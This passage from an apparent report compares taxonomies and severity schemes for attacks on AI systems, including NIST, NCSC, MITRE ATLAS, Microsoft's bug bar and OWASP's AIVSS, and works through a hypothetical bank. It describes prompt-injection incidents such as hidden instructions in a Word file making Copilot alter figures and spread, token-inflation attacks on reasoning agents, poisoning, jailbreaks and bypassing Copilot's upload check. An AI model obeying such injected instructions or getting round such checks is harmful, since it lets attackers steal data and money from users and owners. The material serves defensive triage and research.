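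Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle. For predictive AI, the goals are to break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For generative AI, they add *misuse enablement*, which means getting around the owner's technical restrictions on the system.

Vassilev and colleagues draw each goal as a separate circle, with the goal at the centre, the capabilities an attacker needs around the edge, and attack types attached to those capabilities. Their index for generative AI, however, lists prompt injection under all four goals, with the same reference number each time. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the page where the index begins, but the main text supports the listing. It describes how indirect injection can serve three of the goals and treats jailbreaks, which serve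 the fourth, as a form of direct prompting.

This is consistent, since the circles separate goals and one technique can serve several. A single attack with two goals is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues mention "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks", in which an injected instruction makes a system gather information about its users and then leak it. An incident record can give such an attack several labels, which separate circles don't allow.

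NIST does not list unauthorised action as an attacker goal. Vassilev and colleagues put hijacked agents under integrity, which they define broadly enough to cover any system that works against its intended objectives and produces what the attacker wants. They put emails forwarded to an attacker under privacy. Under this scheme, nobody has to work out who had permission to do what. But a misleading summary and an emptied bank account can carry the same label, even though tighter permissions would prevent only the second. The agencies' category of unauthorised actions is more useful for agents. NIST has since given attacks on agents a separate index in its November 2026 draft, which suggests that the older index did not suit them well.

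### Techniques, stages and flows of information

The NCSC's 2026 paper keeps techniques and goals apart. According to Digital Watch, its seven attack classes cover:

- studying a model to learn how it works or what it was trained on (characterisation and inversion);
- corrupting the training data or the training process;
- tampering with the model's inputs, its stored files or the hardware it runs on.

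A table in the paper links each class to one or more of eight goals. Digital Watch names seven: scouting a system, making it perform worse, using up its resources, planting hidden behaviour, avoiding detection, taking data and getting further into the systems around the model. The NCSC co-led the 2023 guidelines but needed more than three goals for a technical framework. A short list in an introduction has a different purpose, and the longer list would have been harder for a general reader to remember.

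MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, groups attack techniques under *tactics*, the intermediate aims an attacker pursues during an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. The fraud ring that copied the bank's classifier would appear under several tactics, because it opened accounts, gained access to the model through small payments, trained a copy to prepare its attack and then evaded the classifier. Classification by effect mainly records what the ring obtained and what it did at the end. ATLAS gives defenders more chances to notice an attack in progress, but a manager reading a list of tactics learns less about what the bank stands to lose.

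Article 15 of the EU AI Act is a legal requirement that covers only systems the Act treats as high-risk. Providers must make these systems resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. This list mixes techniques with an effect (lost confidentiality) and a weakness (a flaw). That does little harm in a law, which has to tell providers what to guard against, but the list would be a poor basis for counting incidents. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also has the opposite problem to the agencies' "users". Read strictly, it might exclude the bank's own customer, who is entitled to send letters to the agent.

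Wang and Luan sort attacks by how data and models act on each other.

- *Data to model*: poisoned examples, harmful fine-tuning or a jailbreak change what a model does.
- *Model to data*: the attacker uses a model to learn about its training data, for example through membership inference.
- *Model to model*: the attacker copies one model into another.
- *Data to data*: the attacker transforms protected data, for example by removing the hidden watermark that marks a picture as someone's property.

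This scheme divides extraction more finely than the agencies do, because it separates stolen training data from a stolen model. It also shows how attacks affect each other. A copied model can help an attacker recover training data, and Wang and Luan cite a study in which planting a backdoor made a model harder to copy. But the survey deliberately gives little space to ordinary evasion, which earlier surveys cover. The scheme also fits some unauthorised actions poorly, because an agent that pays an unauthorised refund has not changed a model or a dataset in the sense the scheme uses.

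Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) classify attacks on language models by entry point (training data or prompts), phase and the attacker's knowledge in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. Their taxonomy leaves out effects, which they treat separately as a single mathematical test of whether the system's result was acceptable.

The table matches the other schemes to the three effects. The matches are approximate, especially for unauthorised actions.

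| Scheme | Performance effect | Unauthorised action | Extraction | Parts with no clear match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Integrity and availability | None | Privacy, in later versions | Influence and specificity, which describe the attack and not its effect |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity; availability, if errors make the system unusable | Integrity for hijacked agents; privacy for leaked user data | Privacy | Delays and extra computation; misuse |
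| NCSC's 2026 goals | Degrading performance; evading detection | Gaining wider system access | Extracting data | Wasting resources; hidden behaviours; some reconnaissance |
| MITRE ATLAS | Impact, for evasion and damage to a model's accuracy | Several tactics, such as privilege escalation | Exfiltration | Early tactics; denial of service and extra cost |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Altered outputs or performance | Altered use | Confidentiality attacks | Model flaws |
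| Wang and Luan | Data to model | Jailbreaks, on a broad reading | Model to data; model to model | Decryption of data unconnected with a model |

Hidden behaviours have no clear match because their effect depends on what the attacker planted.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report (2025)* argues that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the lists from OWASP, a software security foundation, each cover "only slices" of the problem. Cisco was introducing its own framework, but the gaps in the table support the criticism. In practice, organisations combine schemes. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), whose cyber security centre published the 2023 guidelines in Australia, mapped the risks in its AI supply chain advice to NIST's taxonomy where it could.

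### Inputs that make a model slow or expensive

*OverThink (2025)* describes an attack that makes a reasoning model more expensive to run by increasing the number of tokens it writes before answering. The attacker puts decoy problems into material that the model will read, such as a web page. The decoys look harmless, so they easily get past safety filters, but the model uses many tokens working on them. On three collections of questions, the attack multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by 13, 46 and 12, while the models still produced correct answers.

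A company that answers 100,000 questions a day, using 500 reasoning tokens for each at $10 per million tokens, pays $500 a day for reasoning. If an attacker could get decoys into the material for every question, a 46-fold increase in tokens would raise the daily bill to $23,000, and an accuracy test would not detect the attack.

Agents can waste even more, because the result of one tool request becomes part of the input for later steps. In *Beyond Max Tokens (2026)*, an attack through a malicious tool server multiplied costs by up to 658. With one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the attack worked and the agent still completed its task in 96.2% of cases, compared with 98.1% completion without an attack. In *SkillBloat (2026)*, the attacker tampers with a *skill*, a reusable set of instructions for a coding agent. This raised the cost of one very simple task from $0.21 to $5.41.

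An owner should normally expect a smaller increase in token use than the largest reported figures. The best attacks in *SkillBloat* increased token use by an average of 5 to 10 times, depending on the agent and model, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, lists two other attacks with increases of about nine times. Even a ninefold bill matters to a business with thin margins. In *SkillBloat*, a simple limit on output length reduced the increase but could also stop the agent from finishing its work.

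None of this changes the error under attack, so it needs a measure of its own. If c(x) is the cost of processing an input x, and S is again the set of changes the attacker can make, then

cost increase under attack = max over d in S of c(x + d) / c(x)

A model can give the right answer to every altered input and still have a cost increase of 46.

The agencies wrote "classification or regression performance", which suggests they meant the quality of predictions. Reading "performance" to include speed and cost could let the three-way scheme cover attacks on those too. But it would put inaccurate models and accurate but expensive ones under one label, although the owner would test for and fix the two problems differently.

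Calling the extra computing an unauthorised action, because the attacker had no permission to spend the owner's money, would put nearly every attack in that category. Almost all attacks use some computing time that the owner did not mean to provide.

The three categories work better with a separate label for lost availability or wasted resources. Vassilev and colleagues list *energy-latency attacks*, which waste power or time, under availability. They note that the attacker needs only query access. *Bounded Autonomy (2026)* treats excess cost as a harm even when the agent completes its task. It adds that an attack may also use up the agent's budget and interrupt the work.

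Some attacks on availability fit the existing categories well enough. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected text that tells a chatbot it may not use its search tool, and text that makes it return an empty answer. A missing answer is as useless to the user as a wrong one, so classifying it as degraded performance loses little precision.

### False or useless text

A chatbot's main output is prose, which is neither a class label nor a quantity. However, a language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so every choice is technically a classification, and false text could count as a series of wrong labels.

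Token accuracy doesn't measure what matters, which is whether the whole answer meets some standard. Suppose the correct reply to a customer has 20 tokens, and an attacker changes the one that gives the day a payment is due, so the customer pays late. The reply is still 95% accurate by token. A correct reply in different words might match only half the tokens.

Villa and colleagues show why that standard is hard to write down. They require a helpful answer to be both correct and useful. If a user asks when her next meeting is and the system replies that it is the one after her current meeting, the answer is correct but useless. They argue that no algorithm can define either property for a general-purpose system, so their model simply assumes a test, φ, that somebody supplies. The test can combine separate parts:

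φ = φ₁ and φ₂

φ₁ checks whether the result is helpful, and φ₂ checks whether it is harmless. A result fails if it fails either check, and an investigator can record which check it failed.

"Performance" can therefore include the quality of text if the investigator states the standard used to judge it. This loses little precision when the answer is a payment date or a medical fact, but two investigators with different standards could classify the same recommendation or summary of a long dispute differently. NIST's scheme has the same difficulty. Vassilev and colleagues put false summaries and hidden sources under integrity, but someone still has to decide what the system's intended objectives required.

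### Reconnaissance

The NCSC's 2026 paper counts reconnaissance as a goal. For example, a criminal might send the bank's agent a few harmless messages before attacking it, to find out which tools it has and what it refuses to do. The 2023 list has no obvious place for reconnaissance, although learning about a system resembles extraction.

The agencies' word "sensitive" suggests a narrow definition of extraction. As with leaked instructions, finding out the agent's refund limit counts only if the bank keeps the limit secret. Under a broader definition, every customer would be performing extraction, because each answer carries some information about the model. The narrow definition still covers reconnaissance that harms the owner, but it requires the bank to decide in advance which facts it is protecting, which many organisations have not done.

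Classifying by effect also leaves out attempts that fail. If a criminal sends 50 probing messages and learns nothing, he has caused none of the three effects, so a log organised by effect would be empty, while one organised by tactics would have 50 entries and might give the bank time to block him. Broadening the three categories would not help, because an attempt without a result has no effect to classify. Security teams that want early warning need to record techniques as well.

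### Misuse of a model that works as built

A fraudster asks a writing assistant for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. The assistant writes a good one, which he sends to 500 people who owe him nothing. The assistant worked as its developer intended, and the fraudster did not alter an input to cause a mistake, touch anyone's account or learn anything about the model.

NIST's misuse goal doesn't cover this case either. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for people who get around technical restrictions, for example with a jailbreak, and the fraudster faced no such restriction. Villa and colleagues similarly regard a harmful result as a safety issue rather than a security issue if an attacker has corrupted none of the data passing into or out of the model's training and use.

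The agencies limit their list to unintended behaviours, which is a good reason to leave this case out and deal with it through fraud law and account bans. The provider's terms probably forbid fraud, so one could call the reminder an unauthorised action, but the label would then depend on what the customer does after leaving the service. A plumber with a real unpaid bill could send the same request and receive the same text, and nothing in the provider's records would distinguish the two.

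It is harder to classify the case where someone downloads a model with public weights and retrains it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Vassilev and colleagues count this as misuse because it removes a restriction. The developer did not intend the new behaviour, but the person already has the weights and is changing a copy on his own computer, so the only permission he could have breached is a licence condition. If the licence forbids such changes, the retraining can count as an unauthorised action, but then identical changes to two models get different labels if only one licence forbids them.

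## Judging the severity of a vulnerability by its effect

After classifying its vulnerabilities, a bank still has to decide which to fix first. When someone reports a vulnerability, a security team usually tries to reproduce the attack, then asks what the attacker gained, who was harmed and what the victim had to do for it to work. The last question matters because an attack that requires the victim to click on something fails against anyone who doesn't click.

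Some software companies publish their rules for these decisions, so that outside researchers know which reports the company will act on. Microsoft calls its rules a "bug bar". In August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* added three categories:

- *inference manipulation*: the attacker changes the model's response to individual requests without altering the model;
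- *model manipulation*: the attacker poisons the training data or tampers with the model's design, training code or settings;
- *inferential information disclosure*: the attacker uses a model's answers to work out facts about the model, its training data or other people's inputs.

Only inferential information disclosure corresponds to one of the agencies' effects. The other two categories describe where the attacker intervenes, and Microsoft considers the effect when it sets the severity rating. Microsoft also kept its older categories for problems that AI systems share with other software. Copying weights from a badly configured storage account counts as information disclosure, and making a model respond slowly counts as denial of service, so Microsoft's categories cover lost availability, which the agencies' list does not.

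### Clicks and content

By June 2026 the document had a new title, *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. In it, Microsoft applies the same rules to prompt injection and to altered inputs.

| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing | Critical |
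| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Click once or more | Important |
| Only influence the model's output | Makes no difference | Content issue, with no severity rating |

EchoLeak fits the critical row because the victim's software fetched the attacker's image automatically. In an interview with Fortune (2025), one of its discoverers compared it to "zero click" attacks on phones. Microsoft (2025) also describes leaks in which the assistant presents the web address as a link. Such a flaw is rated only important because the user has to click. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, so a programmer could lower the rating by blocking outside images without making the model any harder to fool.

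Actual ratings don't always match the table. SearchLeak needed one click, which would make it "important" under the table's criteria, but Microsoft rated it "critical", according to CPO Magazine. Microsoft describes the tables as guidelines and also considers how easy an attack is. Needing a click on a link to Microsoft's own website does little to hinder an attacker, which may explain the higher rating.

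The content row fits many performance effects poorly. In Microsoft's earlier guidance, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an altered input may damage a model's classification without giving the attacker new access. Their examples included sending harmless emails to the spam folder and overwhelming administrators with false alarms. The 2026 table gives an altered input a severity rating only if it leads to stolen data or privileged actions. Making a car misread a stop sign involves neither, but it could kill someone. Microsoft reserves the right to classify cases that its document doesn't cover, but a carmaker that copied the table would need to add physical injury to the top row.

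Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, describes a case that is hard to classify. Hidden instructions in a Word document made Copilot change the numbers in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, which could then affect the next document. Copilot wrote a stranger's text into the user's file, which is an unauthorised action, although on a narrow reading this is a content issue because no data left the company. A false figure in a budget can also do more harm than a leaked email. Microsoft evidently took the problem seriously and issued two fixes, but Constantin reports that they did not close the underlying flaw. The researcher, Håkon Måløy, twice extended his planned 90-day wait before publishing, according to En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026).

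### Poisoning and extraction

In 2023 Microsoft rated the severity of poisoning by whom it affected. A poisoned model that could harm other users got a higher rating, while one that affected only the attacker was out of scope. Researchers also had to show that the poisoning affected the finished model. For a backdoor, this meant showing that it survived training and that particular inputs could trigger it.

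The 2026 version has no section on model manipulation, so a researcher who finds a way to poison a Microsoft model can no longer look up the severity rating. Microsoft would have to rate such attacks case by case or use an older category such as tampering.

For extraction, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is. Microsoft sorts information into highly confidential, confidential, general and public.

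| Attack | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model or working out its design | Critical | Important | Low |
| Reconstructing training records, or inferring a missing detail in one | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Recovering another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| Membership inference or property inference | Moderate | Low | Low |

These ratings apply only if the attacker can be confident enough in the result. A membership test that finds very few members might qualify if it is usually right about them, but one that is mostly wrong about the members it flags probably would not.

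Membership inference is rated moderate at most, which seems too low for a model trained only on patients with a rare disease, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Arguably, the attacker has inferred a sensitive detail, which would raise the rating to important. The tables also overlap, so a crafted message that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's input is rated important if classed as input extraction but critical if classed as a prompt injection that needs no click.

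Microsoft listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability in its 2023 post, but its 2026 document states that extracting a system's standing instructions is not one. 0DIN, which publishes its own severity scheme for reports about AI models, still lists prompt extraction because leaked instructions could expose an organisation's methods or plans.

### The dispute over Copilot

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell publicly disagreed with Microsoft over where to draw this line. According to the IT company TecnetOne, he had reported that he could:

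- use direct and indirect prompt injection to expose Copilot's standing instructions;
- get forbidden types of file past the upload check by encoding them as text;
- run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

Microsoft closed the cases, arguing that the behaviours crossed no security boundary, affected only the user's own session and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges. Some other experts called such behaviour a known limitation of language models. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so he believed the fault lay in how Microsoft checked user input.

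Russell's comparison is good evidence against the claim that nobody could have prevented the behaviour, but it doesn't address Microsoft's main argument. A product can be easier to manipulate than its competitor without the manipulation hurting anyone. To prove that the upload bypass was serious, he would have needed to show that a forbidden file could harm someone else or reach something outside the session. He would have needed to show the same for the commands, since the isolated environment exists to contain whatever runs in it.

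One weakness in Microsoft's argument is that bypassing an upload limit can count as an unauthorised action even if it does no damage, because the limit is a rule about what users may do. It would have been clearer to call the bypass a vulnerability with negligible severity. Microsoft uses one test to decide both whether something is a vulnerability and how severe it is, so it does not record harmless breaches. This saves its engineers time, but a harmless breach can become useful to an attacker later.

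Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes a similar case from two years earlier. In January 2024, a researcher reported a way to hide text in characters that people can't see. Microsoft closed the report as low severity the next day. The researcher objected that the technique would be more serious as part of a longer attack. In February he showed its effect on a victim by submitting a complete attack that used the same technique and stole sales data. Microsoft opened a case three days later.

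The security update that followed Russell's reports supports Microsoft's claim that it judges attacks by whom they harm. The update came a week after his disclosure, according to the personal blog HackingPassion, and fixed another prompt injection in Copilot. In that attack, a malicious link took over the victim's own Copilot session and stole data from it (Malwarebytes, *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot*, 2026).

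Other companies disagree in much the same way. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* gives a medium rating to an attack in which a coding assistant follows instructions in a file's name, while the vendor said it was not a security issue. The attack failed on some attempts, and neither a rating such as "medium" nor a yes-or-no decision shows how often an attack works.

### Public records and scores

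Three public systems describe flaws in ordinary software. A *CVE* number identifies one known flaw, usually in a named product. A *CWE* code gives the type of weakness behind it. A *CVSS* score rates its severity from 0 to 10.

CVE suits a flaw that one vendor can fix in one product. It suits evasion less well, because attackers can fool almost any image classifier, and retraining makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. CWE codes describe causes, so they indicate little about effects. Microsoft's records of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2026) and Copilot Web (August 2026) both use CWE-77, the code for command injection, which also covers older programs that run typed text as a command. The code doesn't show whether a language model was involved or what the attacker could obtain, and it encourages the comparison with SQL injection that the NCSC warned against.

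The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) sorts its entries by effect, into security, ethics and performance. It puts altered inputs under security, and problems such as poor accuracy and changes in the data under performance. Stickers on a stop sign would therefore be a security problem and mud on it a performance problem, even if the model made the same mistake. The database is small. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities, all with identifiers from 2022 or 2023, and ten reports.

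CVSS comes closest to measuring effects. Version 4.0 calculates a base score from 11 metrics. Five describe the attack, including whether the victim has to do anything. The other six measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in any others the attack reaches. These metrics can capture a stolen model or a wrongly paid refund, but none measures how often a model's predictions are wrong or by how much.

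OWASP's proposed AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score, C, and adds to it according to what an agent can do:

uplift = (10 − C) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (C + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if an attack is only theoretical. M is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. OWASP rates a score of 9.0 or more as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and anything below 4.0 as low.

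Suppose the bank's engineers give the refund attack a CVSS score of 5.0. They score the agent 1 for autonomy and 1 for taking instructions in ordinary language. They give it 0.5 each for tools, use of context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, and 0 for the other three factors. F is then 4.5. With a demonstrated attack and no safeguards,

AIVSS = 5.0 + 5.0 × 0.45 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

The rating rises from medium to high. If another engineer gave the agent 0 for memory, the score would be 6.9 and the rating would be medium again.

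This method can help the bank decide what to repair. OWASP gives the example of a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 and an AIVSS score of 7.1, where most of the danger comes from the agent's powers. Restricting the agent would do more good than patching the flaw. The method's treatment of safeguards is less convincing. When safeguards are strong, no flaw can score above 6.7 or be rated high, however much damage it could still do. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional. It also warns against averaging scores or comparing decimals within a band, because a step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in risk as a step from 9 to 10.

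Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version of AIVSS to March 2026. In mid-2026, the security company Spektion described the system as early-stage and still at version 0.8.

### Whether raters agree

Scores help to rank vulnerabilities only if different people give similar scores. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) mentions an ordinary software flaw that the US National Vulnerability Database scored 8.8 and the security company Snyk scored 5.5, which are high and medium ratings on the usual bands. CVSS assessments take only about five minutes on average, according to *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), a study of the people who make them.

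There is less evidence on whether raters agree about the severity of attacks on AI. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) averaged the scores that three language models gave to 56 attacks, which hides any disagreement between the models. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tested AIVSS with human raters on 25 threats to a system that lets agents make payments. One person rated all the threats, then eight others from universities and industry each rated 15 of them. Of their 120 ratings, 111 fell in the same severity band as the first person's.

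That 92.5% agreement is encouraging, but some of it could be due to chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. A value at the lower end would mean mediocre agreement. The raters also had an easier task than a security team does, because the questionnaire described how each system was set up. The bank's engineers would first have to agree on what their own agent could do.

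### Rating three attacks on the bank

The thief who splits up his purchases alters an input and spends a cardholder's money without her clicking anything. Read literally, Microsoft's table rates this as critical because he performs a privileged action on her behalf, but the table doesn't account for the amount stolen or how often he can repeat the attack. The bank loses £150 if staff ring the cardholder after the first £150 order, but £300,000 a year if the same trick works on 2,000 stolen cards annually. A moderate rating would be reasonable in the first case and a critical one in the second, although the classifier makes the same kind of error in both.

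The attack by the customer who hides an instruction in her letter is harder to rate with Microsoft's table, because she takes no other customer's data or money and the victim is the bank. If the refund clerk counts as the other user, the agent has performed a privileged action on the clerk's behalf and the flaw is critical. That rating is sensible if the agent can pay any amount. If separate software limits her total refunds to £20, a low rating is enough unless thousands of customers copy her. With AIVSS, a strong safeguard of this kind would lower the score from 7.2 to 4.8, slightly below the engineers' initial CVSS score of 5.0.

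The fraud ring has a working copy of a confidential classifier, which Microsoft rates as critical in its table. That rating makes sense for a company that sells its models, but the bank doesn't sell its classifier, and the copying itself has taken no customer's money. The severity for the bank depends on how much the copy helps with later fraud. If it raises the share of fraudulent payments that get through from 5% to 80%, the bank should treat the copying as seriously as the fraud. Microsoft has a comparable rule for Windows, where a flaw gets the higher rating if it becomes more dangerous when combined with a feature working as designed. But if the bank retrains its classifier every month and the ring's success rate soon falls back to about 5%, a moderate rating is enough.
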